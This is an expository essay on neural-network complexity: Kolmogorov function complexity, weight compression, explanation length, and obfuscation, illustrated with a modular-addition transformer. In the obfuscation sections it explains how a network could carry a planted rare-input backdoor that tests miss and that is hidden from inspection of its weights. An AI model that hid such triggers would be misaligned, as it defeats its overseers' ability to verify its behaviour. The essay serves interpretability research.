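# Three complexities of a neural network: function, weights and human explanation

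## Three ways to measure the complexity of a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. The networks behind today's chatbots have billions of them. Engineers choose a layout (how many layers of units, how many units in each layer, and what each unit does with the numbers it receives) and start from random weights. A training procedure then adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs on example data are good enough. After training, the weights are fixed, and together with the layout they define a mathematical function that gives the network's output for every possible input.

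A trained network can be simple or complex in three senses. Its *function complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest description of which output it gives for each input. Its *weight complexity* is the number of bits needed to store its weights, either exactly or with a stated loss of accuracy. Its *explanation length* is the length of an account of how it works that a stated reader, usually a person, can follow and use. People disagree over whether trained networks are obfuscated, which roughly means that a reader can learn nothing useful by looking inside one that they could not learn by watching it from outside. Part of this disagreement comes from people having different measures in mind.

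### Many weights, one function

The simplest layout has a single layer of hidden units between input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products and an adjustable number called the bias (usually counted among the weights), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. The output is the sum of the hidden units' results, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. For an input x, a ReLU unit with incoming weight 2, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 3 × max(0, 2x + 1) to the output.

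Suppose a hidden unit contributes 3 × max(0, 2x + 1) to the output. Doubling its incoming weight and bias and halving its outgoing weight gives 1.5 × max(0, 4x + 2), which has the same value for every x. The same works for any positive factor, as long as the outgoing weight is divided by it. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged, because the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) proves that in ReLU networks, any sufficiently smooth rule for changing the weights that preserves the function at every setting of the weights is some combination of rescaling and reordering.

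The number of equivalent settings is enormous, but eliminating this redundancy saves little storage. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 orderings. Specifying one of them takes about 525 bits, while the layer's incoming weights, at 100 per unit and 16 bits each, take 160,000. Rescaling also saves little. Deng and colleagues show that it removes one degree of freedom per hidden unit, out of the hundred or more that the unit's weights supply.

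Removing units that a particular network does not need saves more. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth S-shaped rule (the hyperbolic tangent) in place of ReLU, Sussmann proved in 1992 exactly when a network with fewer units can compute the same function. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) turns those conditions into a fast procedure for removing every surplus unit. A unit with outgoing weight zero contributes nothing, so its incoming weights can take any values, or the unit can be deleted. A unit with incoming weight zero contributes a constant, which the output's bias can absorb. Two units with identical incoming weights and biases can merge into one whose outgoing weight is the sum of theirs. Because the S-curve is symmetric, two units whose incoming weights and biases are exact negatives of each other can merge in a similar way. Random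 weights almost never meet these conditions exactly, but when weights nearly meet them, the smaller network computes nearly the same function.

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. The bias in the title of *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) is simplicity bias, the tendency of random or trained networks to compute functions with short descriptions. The map is many-to-one, and settings that give the same function share its function complexity but can differ in weight complexity.

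### Function complexity and the shortest program

The standard way to make "shortest description" precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object and then stops. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first million binary digits of π also have low complexity. Most strings have no such short program. The survey *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the counting argument, which is that there are too few short programs for every string to have its own. Fewer than one string in a thousand of any given length therefore has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

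The idea also applies to functions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) uses K(f) for the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. It applies this measure to networks by treating their outputs as fractions, which is reasonable because computers calculate to finite precision. If a network with a million weights takes in two whole numbers and always returns their sum, its function complexity is the length of a one-line program, regardless of how the network computes the sum.

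The first difficulty with this definition is that the answer depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. If a compiler translates Java into LISP, the shortest LISP program for any object is at most as long as the shortest Java program plus the compiler. The difference between two languages is therefore never more than a constant that is the same for every object. This constant hardly matters beside the billions of bits in a language model's weights, but it can outweigh the difference in complexity between two small functions. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore consider it not very meaningful to state only that an object has a complexity of a certain number of bits.

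The other, worse difficulty is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a program a million bits long could. Then a slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings, in order, for the first with complexity above two million bits, and print that string. But this search program is far shorter than two million bits, and by definition no program that short can print a string of that complexity. One can still approach the true value from above, since each shorter program found for a string lowers the upper bound on its complexity, but in general nobody can tell whether the current bound is close to the true value.

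In practice, researchers use a stand-in, usually an ordinary compression program such as gzip. For a small network that maps yes/no inputs to a yes/no answer, they can simply list the answers for all possible inputs in a fixed order and compress the list. Seven inputs give 128 combinations, so the list is a string of 128 bits. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the new patterns encountered while reading along the string and belongs to the same family of methods as zip compression. The 2018 work on the parameter-function map also measured complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula that a standard minimiser could find for the function.

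These stand-ins err by overestimating complexity. A compressor looks for repetition and uneven frequencies, so it can't shorten the binary digits of π, even though a few lines of code produce them. A low score is therefore good evidence that a function is simple, but a high score may only mean that the compressor missed the pattern. The method also doesn't scale. Each additional yes/no input doubles the length of the list, so the list for a language model would be too long to write out.

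### Weight complexity, exact and approximate

Weights at least sit in a file whose size one can check, but "the number of bits it takes to store the weights" has two meanings, and they give very different figures.

The exact version requires reproducing these weights to the last bit. Many language models store each weight in a 16-bit format, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and seven for the fraction (its finer digits). In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined a language model with about 8 billion weights and found that 9 to 11 of the 256 possible exponents accounted for at least 99% of the weights in each of the largest groups, so an ideal code would need about 2.6 bits for the exponent instead of eight. *ZipServ* (2026) reports similar results for models from three other families. The sign and fraction hardly compress, as *70% Size,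 100% Accuracy* (2025) found. The total is about 10.6 bits per weight, or two thirds of the original file size.

Zhu and colleagues made the same calculation for random numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to the same 16-bit format, and got 10.46 bits per number. When coded one at a time, trained weights therefore compress no better than noise, so the saving is not evidence that the network has learned structure. Some pattern across weights might still allow a much shorter exact description, but the figure of 10.6 bits does not account for it.

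The approximate version allows any weights that do nearly as well as the original ones. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) states the tolerance explicitly. It starts with a network's loss (its average error on data), allows that loss to rise by a chosen amount, and measures how much the network can be compressed before the loss exceeds the limit. The paper treats this as a measure of complexity because two networks with equal loss can hold very different amounts of information. A network that has memorised its training data uses a large fraction of its weights to do so, while one that has found a general rule may need few of them and can be compressed further.

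The usual lossy way to compress a network is quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested how few bits per weight it can use. At 4 bits, good methods lose a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy. At 2 bits, the standard methods, which round each weight separately, fell to about 29% on question answering, the level of random guessing. The best method in the study replaced short groups of weights with entries from a shared codebook, then briefly retrained the codebook. On Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.84 billion weights, it scored 63.8, compared with 71.0 for the original. The model therefore takes about 7.7 gigabytes as released, roughly 5 if its weights compress losslessly as other models' do, 1.9 at 4 bits with almost no loss of accuracy, and 1 at 2 bits with the seven-point drop.

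The seven points are for question answering. On tasks where the model had to write longer answers, two-bit codebook versions of Phi-4-mini kept only about half of the original's average score, whereas one larger model in the study lost nothing. An approximate weight complexity therefore means little unless we specify which test the compressed weights have to pass. A compressed network may also match the original's score while answering some questions differently, in which case it computes a different function.

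The exact and approximate versions of weight complexity can change independently. If a network tolerates rounding off the last few fraction bits of every weight, replacing those bits with random ones barely changes its performance. Its approximate weight complexity stays the same, but its exact weight complexity must now include every random bit. As with Kolmogorov complexity, a measured value of either version is only an upper bound set by the best method tried so far. For networks with one hidden layer, it is easy to find the fewest units that compute exactly the same function. It is harder to determine whether any setting within a given distance of the current weights, computing a similar but not necessarily identical function, can be reduced to a given number of units. Farrugia-Roberts proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no fast method solves every case unless the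 P ≠ NP conjecture is false.

### Two-part codes

Describing a model's weights is seldom enough, because the model's purpose is to describe data. The two-part code counts the bits needed for both. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* writes the total as L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D given H. The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total.

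In the usual story, Alice and Bob both hold the same million photographs, and Alice wants to send Bob the label of each, cat or not cat. Sending the labels directly takes a million bits if the two kinds are equally common. Alice can instead send a trained network first. If the network always gives the correct label a probability of 99%, each label then takes only 0.0145 bits (minus the base-2 logarithm of 0.99), or 14,500 bits in all. Sending the network saves bits if she can describe it in fewer than 985,500 bits. A network that has only memorised the labels would take about as many bits to describe as the labels themselves, so sending it would save nothing.

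The difficulty is in assigning a code length to the network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that Alice must round the weights to some precision before she can send them, and that coarser weights take fewer bits but leave more of the data to encode in the second part. She and Bob must also agree beforehand on which weights get short codes, and Shaw and colleagues stress that this choice is largely free. In theory, they resolve this with a code whose first part has length K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of the network's function, up to a constant. The phrase "description length of the model" can therefore mean weight complexity in one work and function complexity in another.

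The number of bits Alice must send also depends on what Bob already has. Yang and colleagues also analyse a scheme in which Alice never sends weights. Bob knows the layout, the random starting weights and the training procedure, and he retrains the network himself as the labels arrive in batches. Each batch takes fewer bits to send as his copy improves, and at the end he has the same weights as Alice. Bob can therefore get the weights from no more bits than it takes to send the labels this way.

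### Explanation length

Explaining a network to a person differs from describing it to a computer. A description can be understood only if the sender and receiver share a code. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, by the invariance theorem. For people, the corresponding constant is the education needed to understand the explanation, which may be far longer than the explanation itself. An explanation also has to fit the reader's time and working memory, but Kolmogorov's definition doesn't limit how long the shortest program runs or how much memory it uses. Even a three-line program can therefore be impossible to trace by hand.

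The length of an explanation is defined only for a particular reader and a particular question. For a network that screens loan applications, a one-page explanation can be enough for an engineer who builds such networks but would mean nothing to the applicant. Even for the same reader and the same network, "Why did it refuse this application?" may have a two-sentence answer, while "Is there any application for which it would decide on the basis of a postcode?" may need a long one because it covers every possible input.

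The explanation must also meet a standard of completeness and faithfulness. Completeness is how much of the network's behaviour it covers, which could be all decisions, nineteen in twenty, or only those about first-time borrowers. An explanation is *faithful* if the steps it states are the ones the network actually uses, and researchers test this by intervening on the network. If, according to the explanation, a certain group of hidden units compares income with debt, then altering the activity of those units should change the decisions in the way the explanation predicts. "It approves people who are likely to repay" is short and might be accurate about most outcomes, but it leaves out the steps. A printout of all the weights is complete and faithful, but useless to a human reader. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's weights and activations to try to work out which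 algorithm it runs, and they are looking for an explanation between these two extremes.

### Obfuscation

To obfuscate a program is to make its text unintelligible without changing what the program does. Some programmers do this for sport. The winning entry of the 1998 International Obfuscated C Code Contest is a Morse code translator whose source code looks like random typing. Companies do it to keep competitors from copying their methods. Programs also become unintelligible without anyone trying. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) remark in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that every programmer knows total unintelligibility to be "the natural state of computer programs". A network or program is *obfuscated* in this everyday sense if its inner workings give a reader little usable information beyond its behaviour, whether or not anybody intended that.

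Cryptographers wanted a guarantee of obfuscation rather than an impression of it, and the strongest natural one is black-box obfuscation. A black-box obfuscator turns any program into another that computes the same function and is not too much larger or slower. Whatever someone could efficiently work out from the obfuscated text, they could also work out by running the program on inputs and observing only the outputs. Barak and colleagues, who first presented their result in 2001, proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. For some functions, anyone who has the text of a program that computes them can learn a secret, however scrambled the text is, but no efficient tester could discover that secret from inputs and outputs alone. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the functions in their proof are contrived, and the result does not rule out hiding particular programs or giving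 weaker guarantees.

The weaker guarantee that has mattered most is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient procedure can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The definition does not require the obfuscated version to be unreadable in any absolute sense. For years, every known construction depended on new assumptions made for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed that four well-studied assumptions suffice. The advance was theoretical. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, a note for general readers from that November, wrote that fairly simple calculations would take several days of computing.

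No one who trains a network runs a cryptographic obfuscator on it, but obfuscation matters to people who want to check what a network will do. They can test the network or look inside it, and testing is known to miss behavior that occurs only on rare inputs. One of the functions in the 2001 proof returns zeros for every input except a single secret string, for which it returns a second secret string. If the secret input is 128 bits long, a tester trying a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have covered about a trillionth of the possibilities. Yet the function is simple by Kolmogorov's measure, since its shortest program is not much longer than the two secret strings, and anyone who reads that program in plain form sees the exception at once. Likewise, a network that behaves well on every test might still behave badly on some rare input, either because it learned to or because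 an attacker planted the behavior. If the network is obfuscated, its developers can study the weights for as long as they like and still know little more than their tests have already shown them.

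## How the three measures relate, with one small network as the example

Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition followed by taking the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on this task and worked out from its weights which algorithm it runs. The task has since been a standard test case for mechanistic interpretability. It is also small enough that we can quantify function complexity, weight complexity and explanation length for the same network.

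### Bits for the function and bits for the weights

The network reads a, b and an equals sign, gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and answers with the highest-scoring one. Its layout is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut down to a single layer. Each symbol first becomes a list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads copy information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, where 512 hidden units, or neurons, process it. The layer sizes give this count of weights:

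| Part of the network | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (turns a symbol into a list of numbers) | 114 symbols × 128 | 14,592 |
| Positions of the symbols | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention | 4 heads × 4 matrices × 32 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Into the neurons | 512 × 128, plus 512 biases | 66,048 |
| Out of the neurons | 128 × 512 | 65,536 |
| Scores for the answers | 113 × 128 | 14,464 |
| Total | | 226,560 |

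At the usual 32 bits per weight, that makes about 7.25 million bits.

The function needs far fewer bits. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, and each answer takes about 6.82 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 113), so a complete table of answers fits in about 87,000 bits. The weights take up 83 times as much space. A program is smaller still. In many languages, the nine-character expression (a+b)%113 computes the function and takes 72 bits.

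The network computes exactly this function, although it saw only 30% of the pairs in training. It soon got those right but kept failing on the rest until after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking. The final average loss on the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs was 0.00000024, which is too low for the network to have got any of them wrong. A wrong answer means that the correct one got at most half of the probability, so the loss on that pair is at least 0.69, and a single mistake would have raised the average to at least 0.00008.

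The 72 bits describe only the answers. The network also produces 113 scores for each pair, and an exact description of those scores would have to include arbitrary details of these particular weights. A network's function complexity therefore depends on what counts as its output.

### An explanation with circles

The 113 numbers can be placed evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a sum above 112 wraps around past 0, which leaves its remainder after division by 113. The network uses five such circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so adding 1 to a moves it k/113 of the way around. The computation has four steps.

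1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), its coordinates on each circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the neurons produce the coordinates of the sum, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). By a school identity, the cosine equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one gives the sine.
3. For each candidate answer c, the final weights turn the sum back through the angle wc, which gives cos(w(a+b−c)). This is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
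4. The final weights add these values over the five circles, and the total is c's score.

With only one circle, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. For example, the right answer to 100 + 20 is 7, which scores 1 on every circle. On the circle with frequency 14, the eight steps from 7 to 15 come to 112/113 of a full turn, so the wrong answer 15 sits right beside 7 and scores 0.998. On the circle with frequency 35, 15 is almost opposite 7 and scores −0.990. If all five circles count equally, 7 scores 5 in total and 15 scores about 1.4.

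Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network to test whether it uses these steps. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in a single frequency raised the loss by 3% and changed none of the answers. The five cosines account for only 95% of the variation in the scores, and the other 79 neurons do not follow a single frequency as closely. The explanation therefore accounts almost completely for the network's answers but leaves out some of the detail in the scores.

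This explanation takes less than a page for a reader who knows some trigonometry, but its length depends on having the right vocabulary. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports on a similar transformer that multiplies modulo 113. Earlier work had looked for the waves that suit addition, found a dense mixture of all frequencies, and suggested that multiplication uses a less interpretable algorithm. But every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and one can multiply powers by adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴, so 81 × 81 is 3⁸, which leaves the remainder 7. When the analysis labels each number by its exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network, with its weights unchanged, turns out to reduce multiplication to addition.

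### What the neurons do

Step 2 of the explanation above states what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons compute the output. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier researchers could confirm this step only by running the neurons on every possible input, so that part of the explanation was in effect a table of inputs and outputs.

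Yip and colleagues studied a simpler variant of the network that adds modulo 59 and gives a and b fixed, equal attention. The neurons then receive the midpoint between a's and b's positions on the circle, which lies in the direction w(a+b)/2, so they have to double the angle to get w(a+b). Each neuron has a phase φ, an angle that sets where on the circle it responds most strongly. Its activity is roughly ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)), and it adds this activity, multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ), to the score of each candidate c. The phase in the outgoing weights is almost exactly twice that in the incoming weights, and the phases of different neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

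Adding up many such contributions is a standard way to approximate the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and the exact area is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. Apart from the constant ⅔, this is the value that step 3 needs.

The paper measures how much this shortens the explanation by how much computation it takes to check the neurons' behaviour on all inputs. Without an explanation, one has to put each of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs through a layer with 512 × 128 connections, which takes about 228 million operations. The aim was to check the behaviour in time proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, or about 69,000 operations. (Both figures ignore constant factors.) Interpreting the computation as an area achieves this because a single bound on the rectangles' error covers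 every pair.

Running every input shows that the rectangles miss the true area by 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency. The quick check guarantees only that the error is below 48 to 70%, which is more than ten times the actual error. The check also ignores some smaller terms in the scores. One of them matters when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre of the circle and the main signal is weak. Most neurons also carry a second, fainter wave at double the frequency, which makes up for the weak signal. Including this wave makes the explanation more complete but longer.

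The explanation also doesn't fit every network trained this way. Yip and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starts. In 100, every neuron had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights, and 78 of those also showed the doubled phases clearly at every frequency. The other networks give the same answers, but their explanations would need at least a few more clauses.

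The account of the attention heads has changed too. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that networks with trained attention run one algorithm, the "Clock", and networks with fixed attention run another, the "Pizza". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examined both kinds, including two of the original trained networks. In both kinds, the neurons receive one wave in a plus one wave in b, which is the Pizza pattern, and the paper concludes that the Clock circuit does not occur naturally in practice. Researchers were still correcting the explanation of this thoroughly studied network almost three years after the explanation first appeared.

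### From the weights to the function

Anyone who has a network's weights can get its function by running it. One program for the function therefore consists of the shortest description of the weights, followed by a fixed piece of code that rebuilds the network and runs it on a given input. The shortest program for the function cannot be longer than this one, so

function complexity ≤ weight complexity + a constant.

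The constant is the length of the code, including the layout and the rules for rounding. For the addition network, the code fits on a page or two. The function must therefore be simple if the weights have a short description, but it may be simple or complex if their description is long. If the compression is lossy, the inequality applies to the function that the compressed weights compute.

In the example, the one-line program is 72 bits long, while a description of the exact weights can take up to 7.25 million bits. Part of the difference comes from choices that don't affect the function, such as the order of the neurons. Specifying one of the 512! possible orders takes log₂(512!) ≈ 3,875 bits, more than fifty times the length of the program. If the starting weights come from coin flips, every order is equally likely, and by the counting argument for strings, fewer than one order in a thousand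 has a description more than ten bits shorter than 3,875. A short program can recover the order from the weights by sorting the neurons by their incoming weights and comparing the two orders. A description of the exact weights must therefore nearly always contain those 3,875 bits, give or take the length of the sorting program.

Someone could use the order of the neurons to store 484 characters of text, and the network would still add correctly. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (2024) uses this idea to save space in language models, where the arbitrary choice is a rotation of the weights. The sender chooses a rotation that encodes other data she has to send anyway. The receiver works out which rotation she used and recovers the data from it, so the bits that specify the rotation also carry useful data.

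Transformers have more of this freedom than plain ReLU layers. The addition network allows any invertible change of coordinates to its lists of 128 numbers, as long as every part that writes to the lists applies the change and every part that reads from them undoes it. This gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 free numbers. Each attention head allows two similar changes, with 32 × 32 numbers each, which adds 8,192. With one scale factor for each neuron, the total is 25,088, or 11% of the weights. Most transformers have a normalisation step that restricts the change of coordinates to the lists, but this network doesn't. After rounding, all these changes preserve the function only approximately.

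This freedom helps an ordinary compressor very little. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, searched for reordered, rescaled and otherwise equivalent versions of a language model with 135 million weights that a standard compressor could make smaller. The search saved 14,416 bytes out of about 208 million. When the search could also use weights that compute a slightly different function, the savings reached 21%, and 23% for a related model with 360 million weights. At savings just below those maximums, accuracy on standard tests stayed within about half a percentage point of the original.

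Other arbitrary details in the addition network come from the neurons' phases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that one frequency, two magnitudes and two phases are enough to reproduce a neuron's weights closely, so the trained weights are quite compressible if a small error is acceptable. The phases must be spread evenly around the circle for the network to add correctly, but it doesn't matter which neuron has which phase. An exact description of the weights still has to include that assignment.

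### From the function to the weights

For a given layout, suppose that at least one setting of the weights computes the function. With 32 bits per weight, the number of possible settings is finite, so one can list them in a fixed order. A program can go through the list, run the network with each setting on every possible input, compare the outputs with those of the function, and print the first setting that matches throughout. This program contains a description of the function, the layout and a simple search loop. Hence, for at least one setting that computes the function,

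weight complexity ≤ function complexity + a constant.

Together with the previous inequality, this means that the simplest weights for a function are as complex as the function, up to a constant. For the addition network, there must be a setting of all 226,560 weights that adds modulo 113 and has a description about as long as a page or two of code. Nobody will ever find it by trying every setting, because the number of settings has more than two million digits. This doesn't affect the proof, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.

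The proof doesn't show that these weights are readable. Their short description is essentially "the first setting on the list that works", which doesn't explain how they work. Weights that take fewer bits in a more ordinary sense need not be readable either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) examined modular addition networks with weights limited to two or three values. These networks learned wave-based algorithms similar to those of ordinary networks, but were no easier to interpret, and appeared harder because the coarse weights added noise to the patterns.

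The proof doesn't show that training finds these weights either. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them to reduce the loss, without going through any list. Whether it tends towards simpler weights anyway is an empirical question. But trained weights usually have a short description of a different kind. Computers generate "random" starting weights from a short number called a seed. On a machine that always rounds in the same way, the training script, the seed and the rule for choosing the training pairs are enough to reproduce all 7.25 million bits. Describing the order of the neurons then takes no more bits than the seed, instead of the 3,875 bits it takes when the starting weights come from coin flips. The addition network's exact weights may therefore well be simple in Kolmogorov's strict sense.

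This hardly helps anyone who has only the weight file, since a compressor has no practical way to find the script and the seed. Having the script and the seed doesn't explain the network either, because rerunning the script just produces the same unexplained weights.

### Networks compiled from short programs

There is also a direct way to get simple weights for a simple function, without any search or training. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, define a small programming language with addition, comparisons, if statements and loops, and show how to translate any program in it into a ReLU network. Modular addition takes five statements in this language:

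```
s = a + b
big = (s > 112)
over = 113 if big else 0
s = s - over
return s
```

Each variable gets its own unit in the network, and each statement becomes one or two layers. The comparison, for instance, uses the fact that for any whole number s, ReLU(s − 112) − ReLU(s − 113) is 1 if s is greater than 112 and 0 otherwise. The whole program becomes a network with seven layers and 230 weights, most of them 0 or 1. It computes the same function as the trained network, which has nearly a thousand times as many weights.

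A compiled network can also be huge and still have simple weights. A loop becomes a block of layers that the network repeats as many times as the loop could need. The language has no statement for multiplying two variables, so a program has to multiply by repeated addition. For factors up to 112, the product can reach 12,544, and the construction repeats a block of seven layers 12,545 times. The network has about 88,000 layers, but one can describe it by writing the block once and stating how many times it repeats. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that the description of a compiled network is at most a constant times L³V² log B in length, where L is the number of statements, V the number of variables and B the largest value any variable takes.

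In these networks the function, the weights and the explanation are all simple. A reader who has the program can go through the network layer by layer and see which statement each layer carries out. Chatterjee and Sudijono also prove that if the data come from a short program and there are enough examples, the network with the shortest description that fits them will, with high probability, get most new cases right. Ordinary training is not guaranteed to find that network.

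### From the function to the explanation

Suppose an explanation is complete, so that a reader who follows it can work out the network's output for any input. If a computer program can do what this reader does, then the program and the explanation together make up a program for the function. Therefore

length of a complete explanation ≥ function complexity − a constant,

where the constant is the length of the program that stands in for the reader. For a human reader this constant includes their education, so the inequality has force only for functions that are much more complex than that.

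Rao (2025) proves a similar result in *The Limits of AI Explainability* without mentioning a reader. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the network's, and shows that if this function has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the network's, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same complexity.

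Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the network's task. They consider explanations from which one can compute the probability of every output, which they call completely faithful. In the terms used here, such an explanation is complete, but it may leave out the steps the network actually takes. Given an input, one can encode the correct output in two parts, the explanation and some extra bits, with fewer extra bits needed the better the network predicts the output. The length of the explanation plus the average number of extra bits must therefore be at least the average complexity of a correct output given its input, apart from small terms. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a system that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both complete and interpretable, because an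 interpretable explanation has to be short.

The inequality is correct but sets a low minimum. An output's complexity is never much greater than its length, so for a chatbot that writes a page at a time, the inequality can't rule out a complete explanation about a page long. A stronger conclusion would need a lower bound on the complexity of the chatbot's whole function, and no general method can supply one, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

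An incomplete explanation can be much shorter than the function's description. Suppose someone alters the addition network so that it gives random wrong answers on 100 randomly chosen pairs. Specifying the pairs takes about 840 bits and the wrong answers another 680, so a complete explanation has to be about 1,500 bits longer. The explanation "It adds modulo 113" stays the same length and is still correct for 99.2% of pairs. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of the errors in the other 0.8%. Rao also proves that an explanation for a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than one for all inputs, so a person who only needs to understand a few decisions may not need to understand the whole function.

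None of this limits how long an explanation of the network's steps might have to be. "It adds modulo 113" fully describes the original network's answers, but doesn't mention the circles it uses to compute them. The trained transformer and the compiled network compute the same function in different ways, so an explanation of one's steps would be false of the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks with one hidden layer and no attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Both kinds of network compute the same function, so the function's complexity can't determine how much there is to explain.

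### Obfuscated programs can have short descriptions

An obfuscator takes a program and a random seed and produces a scrambled program. Anyone who has the original program, the obfuscator and the seed can run the obfuscator again and get the same scrambled text. Therefore

complexity of the obfuscated program ≤ complexity of the original + complexity of the obfuscator + length of the seed + a constant.

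The scrambled text may be millions of times longer than the original, but this bound does not grow with its length. If the obfuscator needs a lot of randomness, it can generate it all from a seed of a few hundred bits.

The function described earlier returns a second secret string only when its input is the first. A programmer can hide both secrets much as websites protect passwords. The new program stores a hash of the first secret, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and encrypts the second secret with the first as the key. For practical purposes it still computes the same function. Someone reading the code has no better way to find the first secret than testing guesses, which they could also do by running the program without reading its code. Yet two 128-bit secrets, a seed and a few pages of code describe the program completely.

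The same can be true of a network. Chatterjee and Sudijono's language can express the simple bit operations that make up hashing and encryption, so their construction can compile the scrambled program into a ReLU network. This adds only a constant to the length of the description. Some networks therefore have a simple function and compressible weights but contain secrets that no reader can find, because reading them layer by layer recovers only the scrambled program.

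The short description of a trained network has the same form, with the training script in place of the obfuscator and the seed for the starting weights in place of the obfuscator's seed. In both cases a few thousand bytes can expand into millions of apparently random numbers. The number of bits needed to describe the weights therefore does not distinguish the two networks, even though Nanda and colleagues could find the circles in the trained one and nobody can feasibly find the secret in the scrambled one.

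## The view that ordinary training does not produce obfuscated networks

Description length alone can't show whether a network is obfuscated, so people who expect trained networks to be readable argue from how ordinary training works. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on data. Nothing rewards the network for being hard to read, and nobody tampers with the result. Their four main arguments concern different measures of complexity.

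### Training as a search for programs

Program synthesis means searching for a program that fits given examples. Many researchers at the large AI companies and in mechanistic interpretability suspect that deep learning succeeds because it does a workable version of this. On their hypothesis, training searches for simple programs that are built from parts and fit the data.

A program in this sense is a solution made of small steps that each handle only a few values. A lookup table doesn't count, so a network that stored all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would not be running a program, even though it would give the same answers as the network with the circles. The hypothesis is therefore about how the weights produce the function, and nobody can confirm it from the function alone.

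The hypothesis takes as its ideal a learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. This learner considers every program that could have produced the data and assigns higher prior probability to shorter ones. On any sequence of data, its total error exceeds that of any other program by at most a constant, which depends on the other program's complexity. No computer can run this learner exactly, and even the known approximations take exponential time. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, instead adjusts all the weights at once in the direction that lowers the loss. Supporters of the hypothesis think it nevertheless arrives at similar solutions.

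Their best evidence comes from networks that people have managed to read, such as the addition network and InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. In 2020 Olah and colleagues followed the connections between InceptionV1's layers and found that later neurons combine earlier ones in ways that make sense. A neuron that responds to cars gets input from neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies, and one that responds to dogs' heads gets input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Many of these detectors share the same edge detectors in earlier layers, much as programs share subroutines.

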